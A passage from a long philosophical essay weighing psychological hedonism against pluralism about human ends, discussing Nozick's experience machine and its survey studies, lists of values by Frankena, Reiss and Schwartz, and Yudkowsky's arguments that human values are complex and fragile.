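For someone who never has descendants, the extended proposal is the same as psychological hedonism. It therefore has the same trouble explaining a childless soldier who dies for his comrades or a childless novelist who hopes for readers after her death. It would be odd to defend the proposal by restricting it to parents, since childless people do not seem to have fewer kinds of motive than parents do, and some devote their lives to strangers. The experiments described later test whether concern for strangers is ever more than a wish to feel better.

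The formula is also hard to reconcile with people choosing not to have children. With w at 0.4 and an endless family of the kind described above, a new child's V is five times the balance of a single life. If every life has a balance of 50, the child adds 0.4 × 250 = 100 to the prospective mother's utility, twice the value of her own life. Even if raising the child took away all the pleasure she would ever have, she should still have it according to the formula. Making the weight fall with each extra child, as Barro and Becker do, does not help much, because the first child gets the largest weight.

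Many people who could have a happy child decide not to, even though they don't expect anything terrible to result from having one. The obvious fix is to count only the pleasure and pain of descendants who already exist or will exist whatever the person decides. A woman may then care a great deal about any children she has without seeing a reason to have them.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler conjectures that many people would still fall into apathy and despair, and would lose interest in much of what they now do, including research and scholarship whose results they would not have lived to see anyway. He infers that the future existence of people we will never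 meet matters to us much more than we realise.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, makes a similar suggestion about what would be bad about human extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Mogensen asks what is good or bad, whereas Scheffler's conjecture is also about what people want, so the conjecture bears more directly on the extended proposal.

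Some of the despair would have ordinary causes. The last generation would grow old with nobody to nurse them or grow their food, and their parents would be distressed for them as well as for themselves. Another of Scheffler's scenarios removes these causes. A man learns that he will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after his death. If he is old and has no descendants, the disaster will change his balance of pleasure and pain only through his distress at knowing about it. The extended proposal implies that he should want only to stop thinking about the asteroid. If he would give up some comfort to prevent the collision, even after someone offered to make him forget it, he values something besides his own and his descendants' pleasure and pain.

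Scheffler has no survey or experiment to support his conjecture, and people are bad at predicting how they would react to catastrophes. In a reply printed with his lectures, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people might find reasons to go on caring for one another. Distress alone also does not establish a terminal value, as the example of the fork on the plate showed.

The extended proposal is also hard to apply to parents in Scheffler's world without births. Suppose a woman has two grown-up children and had hoped for grandchildren. If people not yet conceived count, and w is 0.4, infertility reduces her total from 250 to 90. If they do not count, she loses only whatever pleasure she and her children would have had from the grandchildren. Counting possible grandchildren makes her despair easier to explain, but makes it harder to explain why so many happy couples decide not to have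 children.

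## The experience machine

If people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, they should be willing to trade everything else for enough of both. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that would make this trade possible. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. You could choose your experiences in advance, including ones drawn from other people's lives. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

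The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a 1989 version in which Nozick removed some reasons for refusing to plug in. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help other people. Users forget that they plugged in, so knowing that the pleasure is artificial can't spoil it. Nozick also wanted people to ignore any distress they felt while deciding, since a short period of misery is outweighed by a lifetime of pleasure. He still expected most people to refuse.

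### Two arguments against hedonism

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about value, but one can also use it against psychological hedonism:

1. Someone who ultimately wanted only her own pleasure and freedom from pain would plug in if she believed that the machine would give her a better balance of the two than ordinary life.
2. Some people believe this about the machine and still refuse.
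3. They refuse because of what they ultimately want, and not because of a mistake, a habit or a bias.
4. So some people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure and freedom from pain.

The argument against hedonism about value is different:

1. If only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant life outside it.
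2. Most reasonable people, considering only what is good for them, prefer the life outside.
3. The best explanation of their preference is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So hedonism about value is false.

The third premise in each argument is an additional assumption. It connects a person's choice with their ends in the argument about motives, and what people prefer with what is good for them in the argument about value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second connection can't be a matter of logic. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is mistaken.

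The argument about motives also requires fewer people to refuse than the argument about value does. One person who understands the offer and refuses it for the right reason is enough to refute psychological hedonism, whereas the argument about value relies on a widespread preference. If half the population would plug in, the argument about value is seriously weakened, but the argument about motives may still hold.

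### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that scientific work could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

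A scientist who takes the pill gives up the real discovery but keeps his body, his family and his surroundings, so he has fewer distracting reasons to refuse than someone asked to enter a tank. Yudkowsky does not think a discovery has much value if nobody enjoys it, just as he would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a room nobody enters. He wants both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it.

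That still goes beyond the hedonist's list. Suppose two futures contain the same joy, but only one contains a discovery. If Yudkowsky prefers that one for the sake of the discovery itself, the list is incomplete. He also says he would refuse to live among simulated people even if he could take a pill to forget they were simulated, which counts against a hedonist's suspicion that he just dislikes the thought of being fooled.

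### Attachment to the familiar

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality when he gave them Nozick's scenario. The most influential hedonist reply is that such people show status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are.

There is independent evidence for this bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, though about half should have received the item they liked less.

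In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the reply by reversing Nozick's case. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in a machine. In the wording quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the people in charge apologise for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between going back to real life and staying in the machine with no memory of the conversation.

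De Brigard gave different descriptions of real life to groups of 24 students. Only three students chose to go back when real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with half when it was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, he told students only that real life was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent stayed in the machine. He concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is real or not.

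Another possible explanation for his result is that someone who leaves the machine loses everyone he has ever known, even if they were simulations. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011 and ran a similar test on a more varied sample from two countries. He stressed that people who left would have to start life anew, and 71 per cent chose to stay. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that reversing the case does not remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo.

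Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. About 55 per cent of roughly 80 students said the machine would be best for him.

Weijers had changed several things at once, but he also tested intermediate versions (Weijers 2018, in *Experience Machine Experiments*). Tidying up Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Having students decide for a stranger instead of themselves raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality added 12 more. Dividing the past had a similar effect in an earlier run with slightly different wording, where 75 of 124 students chose the machine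 when Boris had lived in both, compared with 45 of 93 when he had not.

These results considerably weaken the argument about value, which needs most people to prefer reality. Rowland replies that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable, so someone might choose it for him while thinking that contact with reality is also good but less important. De Brigard's students also seem to have weighed reality against other things, since many more of them gave it up when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

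Rowland therefore ran a version in which Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good. But he had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

A more serious difficulty is the freebie problem. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure is good in itself should still choose reality for Boris, because he would lose no pleasure and reality might have some value of its own. A better test would make the real life slightly less pleasant, perhaps by adding one headache, so that people could not choose reality without giving up some pleasure.

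Most of these results bear only indirectly on psychological hedonism. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for someone rather than what people wanted. Even if 55 per cent of students would choose the machine, a psychological hedonist would still have to explain the other 45 per cent.

Status quo bias could explain refusals to enter the machine in two ways. Suppose a woman expects 60 units of pleasure from the rest of her present life and 100 from the machine. According to Weijers, people tend to count losses about twice as heavily as equivalent gains. She would then count the loss of 60 as 120, more than the gain of 100, and refuse. A hedonist can accept this explanation, because the woman cares only about pleasure and has weighed it badly. But she might weigh the pleasure correctly and still refuse because she wants to go on living her own life, with her own friends and work. In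 that case she values the familiar as an end in itself, and hedonism doesn't count it as one.

Showing her the sum and seeing whether she changes her mind would not conclusively separate these explanations, because people who know about a bias often still show it. In his more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) attributes refusals to risk aversion as well as status quo bias. A woman who refuses because she fears the machine will give her less pleasure than promised is still pursuing pleasure, but one who refuses because she won't risk losing her husband may be pursuing something else.

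### Distrust of the machine

Someone who refuses because she expects the machine to break down is acting as a hedonist would. Nozick stipulated that the machine works, but people do not always accept this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found that 34 per cent of the students who refused had rejected some part of the scenario, and another 10 per cent had added something to it. He put students who found the machine scary or unnatural in the second group. That seems unfair to Nozick, since the machine's artificiality is one of his own reasons for refusing.

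Even without both groups, about 37 of the 66 students who refused remain. Some of them gave no useful reason and others may not have known their real one, but distrust is unlikely to explain all of their refusals.

Philosophers are not much better than laypeople at following the thought experiment's rules. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2019) tested whether professional training protects people from irrelevant influences. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople misread or resisted the scenario. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the scenario. One philosopher refused because they could not ignore their husband and son, and another because their girlfriend would be sad.

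Some published objections also depend on distrust. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that a machine that wipes your memory might replace you with someone else. Christopher Belshaw thinks the machine would have to change you drastically before you could believe you were a great novelist. People who share these fears have a good hedonistic reason to refuse, because they do not expect to be there to enjoy the pleasure.

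Replacing the machine with something more familiar also changes people's answers. In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered some people an experience machine and others a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. 29 per cent accepted the machine, while 53 per cent accepted the pill. Distrust of tanks and electrodes may explain part of the difference. But people who took the pill would also stay in contact with the world. They would still see their real friends and do their real work, and would feel better than their circumstances warranted. Those who accepted the pill but would have refused the machine may have cared about contact with reality, as Nozick thought.

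Yudkowsky's pill also leaves a person in the real world, but it would replace a particular achievement. Someone could accept a pill that made every day more pleasant and still refuse one that replaced his research.

Smith also objected to all such surveys because people filling in a questionnaire are not facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that calm respondents may judge better what is valuable. This is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about value, but a much weaker defence of them as evidence about motives, where the question is what people would actually choose.

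### Displeasure at the thought

A hedonist may accept that people understand the offer, but say they refuse it because the thought of the tank is unpleasant. In 2000 the philosopher Matthew Silverstein gave a general version of this reply, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. A hedonist could claim more modestly that present distress sways some people, just as fear keeps them from the dentist even when they know that going would spare them pain later. Nozick told his readers to ignore such distress, but they may not have been able to.

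A woman who is horrified by the thought of the tank may refuse to enter it in order to stop feeling horrified. In that case she wants relief, which is on the hedonist's list. Or the horror may make her want to go on living among real people, and she may refuse for that reason. The hedonist has then explained what produces her desire but hasn't shown that it is a desire for pleasure. Carruthers's account of choice by anticipated feeling allows for this second possibility.

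If the woman wanted only relief from her horror, the machine would provide it, since she would forget the horror as soon as she was inside. A sedative would also relieve it. If she takes one and still refuses to enter the machine, she wants something other than relief.

If she accepts instead, this does not prove hedonism, because the sedative may have removed her desire along with the feeling that produced it. A drug that destroyed a father's affection might stop him helping his daughter, but this would not show that he had only ever helped her to make himself feel better. A better test is to ask the woman beforehand whether she wants a sedative that will lead her to plug in. Someone who wanted only to lose her horror and then have as much pleasure as possible should be glad to take it. If the woman refuses because she does not want to end up in the tank, she wants something that neither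 the sedative nor the machine can give her.

She might also refuse the sedative out of horror, and the hedonist can repeat his explanation for each further refusal. But he is then assuming what he had to prove, that every aversion is really an attempt to escape a feeling. Silverstein's claim about how desires form does not prove this either, because pleasure can produce a desire for something other than pleasure, as Garson's reinforcement hedonism allows.

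### Would a parent put the children in?

A parent who refuses to enter the machine alone may be acting consistently with the extended hedonic proposal. Suppose that entering would add 100 units to a mother's balance of pleasure over pain and subtract 150 from the balance of each of the two children she left behind. With a weight w of 1/2 on each child's balance, her total changes by 100 − ½(150 + 150) = −50, so she should stay. If she wanted only her own peace of mind, w would be 0 and she should enter, because the machine would make her believe that her children were thriving. A mother who stays for her children's sake is therefore some evidence for the direct reading of parental concern.

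The proposal cannot explain every refusal made for the sake of other people. In Löhr's survey, some respondents refused the machine because of a husband or girlfriend. These partners were not the respondents' descendants, so the proposal gives them no extra weight that would justify refusing.

Weijers came closest to testing whether people would choose the machine if their families were provided for. He told 140 American adults to ignore the effects on others and asked whether accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. Forty-two per cent said yes. He told another 101 that all their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places in machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68 per cent said yes.

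Weijers takes the difference to show how much of reality's appeal comes from existing relationships. The extended proposal suggests another explanation, that people are happier to leave once their families will be all right without them. One could separate these explanations by imagining that a perfect double takes the mother's place, so her children never notice she has gone and are just as happy as before. On the extended proposal, she should now plug in. If she refuses because she wants to bring up her children herself, she has an end that is neither her own pleasure nor theirs. In Weijers's second group, 32 per cent turned the machine down even though their families were already in machines of their own.

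Now suppose she can put the children in too, and everyone will gain 100 units. Her total rises by 100 for herself and 50 for each child. The extended proposal implies that she should enrol the whole family, even if they will never meet again, provided each of them has the experience of a loving family.

Many parents would probably refuse. Some would distrust the machine more when their children's lives depended on it, which is consistent with the proposal. Others would say that the children should decide for themselves when they are older. This is also consistent with the proposal if the parents think that people who choose for themselves end up happier. But in this story the parents know that the children will be happier in the machine. If they still want to let the children choose, they value their children's freedom apart from any pleasure it brings. Parents who want their children to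 have real friends, or to do good in the world and not just seem to, also want something that the proposal leaves out.

A parent who would put her children in the machine may still want them to live in the real world but value the extra happiness more, so her choice does not confirm the proposal. A test would have to follow Rowland and make the children equally happy either way. The extended proposal then implies that she should be indifferent. If she would put up with a headache to keep them in the real world, she has a terminal value that the proposal leaves out.

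She may also answer differently for her children than for herself. A father might be tempted by the tank but refuse it for his son because he has hopes for what the boy will do. Another might let his son have a life of bliss but stay outside himself to finish his work. Both want something more than pleasure, the first for his son and the second for himself. The proposal can't account for either father because it counts only pleasure and pain for both parent and child.

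Status quo bias could still distort a parent's answer, and De Brigard's reversal can help detect it. Applied to parents, the reversal has a mother learn that her grown-up children have been in machines since birth, are happy there, and would be somewhat less happy if she woke them. If she would neither put her children in nor take them out, she may only be reluctant to disturb their lives. But that reluctance cannot explain both answers if she would refuse to put them in and would also want to wake them.

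## Longer lists of ends, and the argument that human values are complex

If a father keeps his son out of the experience machine because of what he hopes the boy will do, he wants something besides pleasure. Pluralists about motives have to say what else people want for its own sake, and several writers have drawn up lists.

### Frankena's list

The philosopher William Frankena published the best-known list in his textbook *Ethics* (1963). (The LessWrong post that tried to reduce every value to happiness began with its first two items.) Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about artificial intelligence, gives the whole list as a sample of what many people and cultures seem to value for its own sake. One can sort the items into seven groups:

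- life and health: being alive, conscious, active and strong
- good feeling: pleasure, satisfaction, happiness and contentment
- knowledge: truth, understanding and wisdom
- beauty: harmonious things, and the experience of contemplating them
- other people: love, friendship, cooperation, moral virtue, justice and a good reputation
- running one's own life: freedom, power, achievement and self-expression
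- safety and excitement: peace and security, but also adventure and novelty

The extended hedonic proposal counts only the good feelings as ends and has to explain the rest as means to them. Frankena lists aesthetic experience as well as beauty, and experiences of achievement as well as power. A hedonist can accept that people want these experiences for their own sake if they are pleasant, but has to deny that people want beauty or power for their own sake.

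The list also mixes what people want with what they think is good. Someone can believe that a fair distribution of wealth is good in itself and never act to bring it about. Such a belief is not evidence against the extended proposal.

### Lists made from questionnaires

To find out what people want, the psychologist Steven Reiss worked with Susan Havercamp in the 1990s to collect several hundred statements about goals and have large groups of people rate them. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together from one person to the next. If people who say they love learning also tend to say they love puzzles, the two statements count towards one desire, such as curiosity.

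The first analyses produced fifteen desires, and Reiss later settled on sixteen: power, curiosity, independence, status, social contact, vengeance, honour, idealism, exercise, romance, family, order, eating, acceptance, tranquillity and saving. Honour means keeping to a traditional moral code, idealism means improving society, and saving means collecting and keeping things. Concern for descendants appears in the list only as family, the desire to raise one's own children, which is different from wanting them to enjoy themselves.

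Reiss linked each desire with a characteristic feeling, such as wonder with curiosity and vindication with vengeance. A hedonist could say that these feelings are what people really want. Reiss thought that enjoyment was a by-product of getting what one wants, but his method cannot settle the matter, because factor analysis detects only differences between people. If everyone wanted nothing but pleasure, and some got it from books and others from revenge, their ratings would fall into much the same groups. A desire that everyone had equally strongly would not show up, so such a questionnaire could miss the wish to escape agony.

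The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's method of asking people about their values. In a study of twenty countries published in 1992, he had people rate how important each of 56 values was as a guiding principle in their lives. He sorted these into ten kinds: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, opposite each other.

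Schwartz defined hedonism as pleasure and sensual enjoyment for oneself. He and Anat Bardi compared many countries in 2001 and found that people usually rated benevolence highest and hedonism well below it. This is only weak evidence against psychological hedonism. Schwartz's "hedonism" is much narrower than the philosophers', since it leaves out pride and relief from guilt. People asked for their guiding principles may also name what they admire rather than what motivates them, and someone who rates kindness above pleasure may still spend every evening on their own enjoyment.

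In *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Human Motives* (2017), Jennifer Talevich and colleagues gathered 161 motives from about a century of psychological writing and sorted them into nested groups, based on how similar people judged them to be. The three broadest groups were meaning, communion and agency. The next level had nine, including morality and virtue, family, health, mastery, and financial and occupational success. Because the groups are based on similarity, they don't show which motives people hold for their own sake, and most people want a salary, for example, for some further reason.

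All three projects show that people can tell many goals apart, and Reiss and Schwartz also show that people differ in how much they care about each. Pluralism would be hard to believe if these findings were false, but hedonists can accept them too, because none of the methods separates ends from means.

### Truth and control

In *Truth, control, and value motivations* (2014), the psychologists Cornwell, Franks and Higgins object to treating the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain as the basis of all motivation. They argue that people and other animals have three motives: value, the desire for good results; truth, the desire to establish what is real; and control, the desire to manage what happens.

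Most of their evidence comes from animals. In the classic study of curiosity that they cite, rhesus macaques worked at a mechanical puzzle without any reward, and adding food tended to disrupt their learning. Rats will give up a known reward and take risks to explore somewhere new.

As examples of animals seeking control, Cornwell and colleagues describe rats that pushed aside a dish of free food to press a lever for pellets of the same food, and monkeys that gave up their favourite treat for the chance to choose among several foods, many of which they disliked. In another experiment, some rats spent much of their time keeping their cage dark, which makes rats feel safe. When the researchers moved all the rats to an apparatus containing something noxious, these rats spent the most time close to the noxious object, burying it.

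The puzzle and the lever are good evidence against the view that animals act only for rewards such as food, but they are compatible with hedonism, because the monkeys may have enjoyed the puzzle and the rats may have enjoyed pressing the lever. Burying something noxious may be unpleasant for a minute but prevent something worse later. The monkeys that gave up their favourite treat are harder for a hedonist to explain. The hedonist has to suppose that choosing gave them more pleasure than the treat would have, which is possible but would need some independent evidence.

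The evidence about people is weaker, and several of the studies are the psychologists' own unpublished work. In one experiment they describe, students judged whether ten acts, including murder and falsely telling a friend that she does not look fat, were morally acceptable. Four people working for the experimenters posed as participants and sometimes all gave a verdict that at least 97 per cent of people had rejected in private. The students were more likely to go along with the four when the right answer was less obvious, and they tended to keep their new opinions when they later answered alone.

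Cornwell and colleagues conclude that the students wanted to find the moral truth, because students who only wanted to fit in should have gone along equally often whatever the act. But agreeing that murder is acceptable is more embarrassing than agreeing about a white lie, so a student who only wanted to fit in might also refuse to agree about murder. The students' later private answers are better evidence that they wanted to be right. They could still have wanted this as a means to acting well or avoiding guilt, since both require knowing which acts are wrong.

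The psychologists also argue that nobody can pursue good results effectively without some understanding of the world and some ability to act on it. This is true, but it shows only that truth and control are useful for almost any purpose, not that people want them for their own sake. Still, their usefulness may explain why animals evolved to seek them directly, and Yudkowsky makes a general argument of this kind.

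### Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) tries to explain why humans have so many ends. One can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, whatever else they do.
2. It did not produce animals that want to leave copies of their genes. It produced animals with many separate drives towards things that usually led to more offspring.
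3. People now pursue the objects of these drives as ends, whether or not offspring result.
4. So people have many terminal values, and no short formula captures them.

The premise about genes is ordinary biology. Natural selection favours traits that aid survival only so far as they help reproduction. It would select against skin of steel if animals with that skin had 1 per cent fewer offspring.

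It is less obvious why this single criterion did not produce a single desire. Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle want only to spread its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no young, and explore because exploring often helps spread its genes. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she took more from the family than she contributed, and then kill herself.

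According to Yudkowsky, such creatures don't exist because brains evolved rewards before they evolved the ability to plan. An animal without human foresight cannot work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which will keep it alive through the winter so that it can have young the next summer. But it can learn where to find apples if apples taste good. Over millions of years, animals evolved rewards for eating, mating, building nests, helping siblings and making allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This was a much smaller change than replacing all the old drives with a single desire for reproduction, a concept that nobody had yet formed.

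The best evidence that people pursue these things as ends is that they pursue them even when doing so does not help them reproduce. They have sex with contraception, eat sweets that harm their health and listen to Bach. Learning about evolution does not usually make them regret this or decide to have as many children as possible, so reproduction, at least, is not what most people ultimately want.

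But a hedonist can accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky describes early humans as planning how to get rewards, and "reward" can mean either the apple or the pleasure of eating it. If people want the apple, sex and friendship for their own sake, they have many terminal values, but if they want these things only for the pleasure, they have one. Natural selection could have produced either kind of mind. Sober and Wilson tried to show that the first kind was more likely for parental care, but Yudkowsky gives no such argument for the other drives.

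When someone says that people want one thing only in order to get another, the Arbital entry recommends looking for a better way of getting the other thing. For example, a hedonist may say that people want freedom only because it makes them happy, and a little more freedom often does. But someone with unlimited power who cared only about happiness would ignore freedom and fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If we object that these brains are not free, we seem to want freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

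This test is useful, but it returns us to the experience machine and its problems of bias and distrust. The case for many ends therefore rests mainly on what people would choose. Evolution explains how people could have acquired many ends, and removes one reason to expect only one.

### Many ends and complex ends

Yudkowsky's conclusion also mentions a short formula, which relates to the technical sense of "complexity" used on Arbital. In this sense, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, the complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce them. According to the Arbital entry, a program specifying what people value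 would have to be long. The entry is meant to warn people who hope to give an AI system a simple goal.

Complexity in this sense differs from pluralism. Someone who wanted only diamonds and paperclips would have two terminal values, and a short program could specify both. Conversely, a hedonist could hold that people want only pleasure, but that pleasure is a brain state that takes a long program to define. If so, human values would be complex and the extended proposal could still be true.

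The entry argues that our values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle generates those facts, and that a nearly right description of them can still lead to a worthless outcome. It supports the second claim with a counting argument. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so hardly any long file can be compressed into a short one. Fewer than one 1,000-byte file in a million billion billion can shrink to 990 bytes. Reducing all human values to pleasure would require far greater compression.

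The argument would be strong if human values were like a file chosen at random. But a few laws of motion can reproduce most of a very long table of the planets' positions over a thousand years. We can't settle whether our values are more like that table or a random file by counting files. Even according to the entry, one can't definitely establish the thesis without first settling what it means for something to be valuable.

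The third claim is the subject of Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that enjoys everything humans enjoy but does not care whether the enjoyment corresponds to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.

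Whether leaving out one value is disastrous depends on how the values combine. Suppose someone can divide 10 units of effort between pleasure and variety. If the worth of a life is pleasure *plus* variety, the total is 10 however the effort is divided, so ignoring variety does no harm. If it is pleasure *times* variety, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while putting everything into pleasure gives 10 × 0 = 0. Yudkowsky's examples make sense if at least some human values combine by something like multiplication.

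A hedonist will say that repetition is bad only because it bores us, and that a mind incapable of boredom would lose nothing by it. A thought experiment can test this claim. An operation would remove your capacity for boredom, so that you could relive your best afternoon forever with undiminished pleasure, and your children could have it too. The extended proposal implies that you should accept if nothing else offers more pleasure. Anyone who refuses because they want to do new things, and not just to avoid boredom, wants variety for its own sake.

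Many people wish they got bored less easily, and with enough reflection a person might decide that boredom is just a nuisance. They might decide the same about other drives, such as the desire for revenge. Evolution may therefore have given people more drives than they would choose to keep. Discarding those drives would shorten the list of what people value on reflection, but it would leave only pleasure and pain if they also gave up knowledge, friendship and freedom as ends.

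### Values that nobody adds up

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a similar account of where values come from but rejects the idea of a utility function. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, begins with the fact that living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die. An animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry can't learn to avoid it. Animals that spit out bitter berries survive more often, because the taste makes them reject poison before it kills them. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", meaning substitutes for natural selection.

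These mechanisms come in layers. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn, and imagination lets her avoid the thorn bush before she feels any pain. Later layers include feelings, beliefs and social norms. According to Heylighen, people are unaware of most of these influences, which would explain why someone who keeps asking why she wants something may run out of answers before reaching an end.

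Heylighen and Yudkowsky agree that many drives are proxies for reproductive fitness, but they disagree about how closely the drives still track it. Heylighen thinks that natural selection keeps correcting the drives by eliminating organisms that systematically make bad choices. Yudkowsky stresses how far the drives have diverged from fitness. Contraception seems to support Yudkowsky, since billions of people have used it for decades and selection has not had time to change their desires. The correction Heylighen describes may work over thousands of generations, but we can infer little from it about what people want now.

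The greater disagreement is about whether people have a utility function at all. Heylighen denies that the brain ever combines its many evaluations into one score. His example is a shopper who cares about price, safety, beauty, reliability and much else. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, she could not say exactly how each product scores on each criterion, or whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or one and a half times as much.

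This counts against Bentham's picture of a person who adds up pleasures and pains. But most of the shopper's 24 criteria for a washing machine are means, not terminal values. She wants a low price so that she can buy other things, and a reliable machine so that it will wash her clothes. The decision model also does not require her brain to calculate a score. If she ranked all possible futures consistently, a utility function could describe her ranking. Heylighen's account would be a greater problem for the model if her choices were inconsistent because different drives determined them on different days.

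It is also unclear whether Heylighen's account favours pluralism. He says people imagine possible futures as attractive or repulsive and choose among them. This is close to Carruthers's view of how feeling guides choice, but Carruthers had to argue separately that people want the things they imagine and not the feelings. Heylighen does not give that argument, perhaps because his main purpose is to show that present AI systems lack such drives.

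### Simple aims in a complicated world

Hedonists can reply to arguments from the variety of human life that a simple aim can produce very complicated behaviour. Heylighen's own discussion of chess provides an example. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. Players have written many books of advice about openings, pawns and control of the centre, but all they need to want is checkmate. Natural selection has similarly produced orchids, whales and peacocks through a single criterion.

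Similarly, a person who wanted only pleasure would have good reason to seek food, friends, money and an education. A list of everything that person pursued might look something like Frankena's, so the length of such a list is not evidence for pluralism. But chess players who want only to win give up a pawn as soon as they see that losing it helps. The hedonist has to show that people would give up friends and knowledge just as readily for more pleasure.

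### The usual causes of happiness

A related reply explains why people sincerely believe they value other things. *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that our "values" began as rules of thumb that reliably improve how people feel in the long run. People are bad at calculating what will make them happy, so they do better by following a rule such as "be honest" or "keep your friends". In time they come to treat the rule as valuable in itself. On this view, the items on a list like Frankena's are the usual causes of good feeling.

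The writer offers to bet $2,000 to $1 that anyone being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes. The writer would almost certainly win, but that would show only that extreme suffering can outweigh other things, as the black hole outweighed the sister's recovery. A prisoner who begged his torturers to stop could still have cared about the comrades he was protecting.

John Tilley's encyclopedia article *Hedonism* (2012) presents an older argument for a similar conclusion, by the philosopher Ralph Blake. Blake thought that beauty seems to lose its value when we imagine that nobody has ever taken or will ever take pleasure in it, and he concluded that its value must lie in the pleasure. His argument is about what is good, but we can apply it to motives by asking whether people would still want beauty, knowledge or friendship if nobody could ever enjoy them.

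Tilley objects that people who try this thought experiment get different results. Even if they all agreed with Blake, the experiment wouldn't show that pleasure is all that matters. If worth is pleasure times variety, taking away either one brings the total to zero. Blake would also have to keep the pleasure the same, take away the beauty, and find that no value was lost.

### What belongs on a list

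Long lists often look arbitrary. Reiss's list of desires grew from fifteen to sixteen, and Schwartz later divided his ten values into nineteen. Frankena's list ends with "etc." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankena left out the love and knowledge of God because he thought "love" and "knowledge" already covered them, though many believers would put God first. A critic may fairly ask what the items have in common and how anyone could tell when the list is finished.

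The pluralist can answer that the items need nothing in common except that people want them for their own sake. The thirteen recognised vitamins have no shared chemical structure. They are grouped together because the body needs small amounts of them and cannot make enough for itself. If Yudkowsky is right about evolution, we should expect human ends to be similarly varied, since each drive evolved because it happened to help our ancestors reproduce.

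The extended proposal also has more than one end. Tilley points out that pleasure and the absence of pain seem to be different things, so even an ordinary hedonist may have two ends, and adding descendants makes the list longer. A person who wants pleasure for herself, relief from pain, and the same for her children already has to decide how much each counts, so she loses one advantage of having a single end, which is that it makes choices easy to compare.

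The critic is right that adding items can become too easy. Early in the twentieth century, some psychologists explained fighting by an instinct of pugnacity and collecting by an instinct of acquisition, which did little more than rename the behaviour. "Curiosity" is just as empty unless it means more than that people sometimes look for information and predicts what a person will do elsewhere, such as paying to learn the answer to a question that has no practical use. A pluralist should add an item only when it predicts behaviour that the existing items do not.

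### Means that become ends

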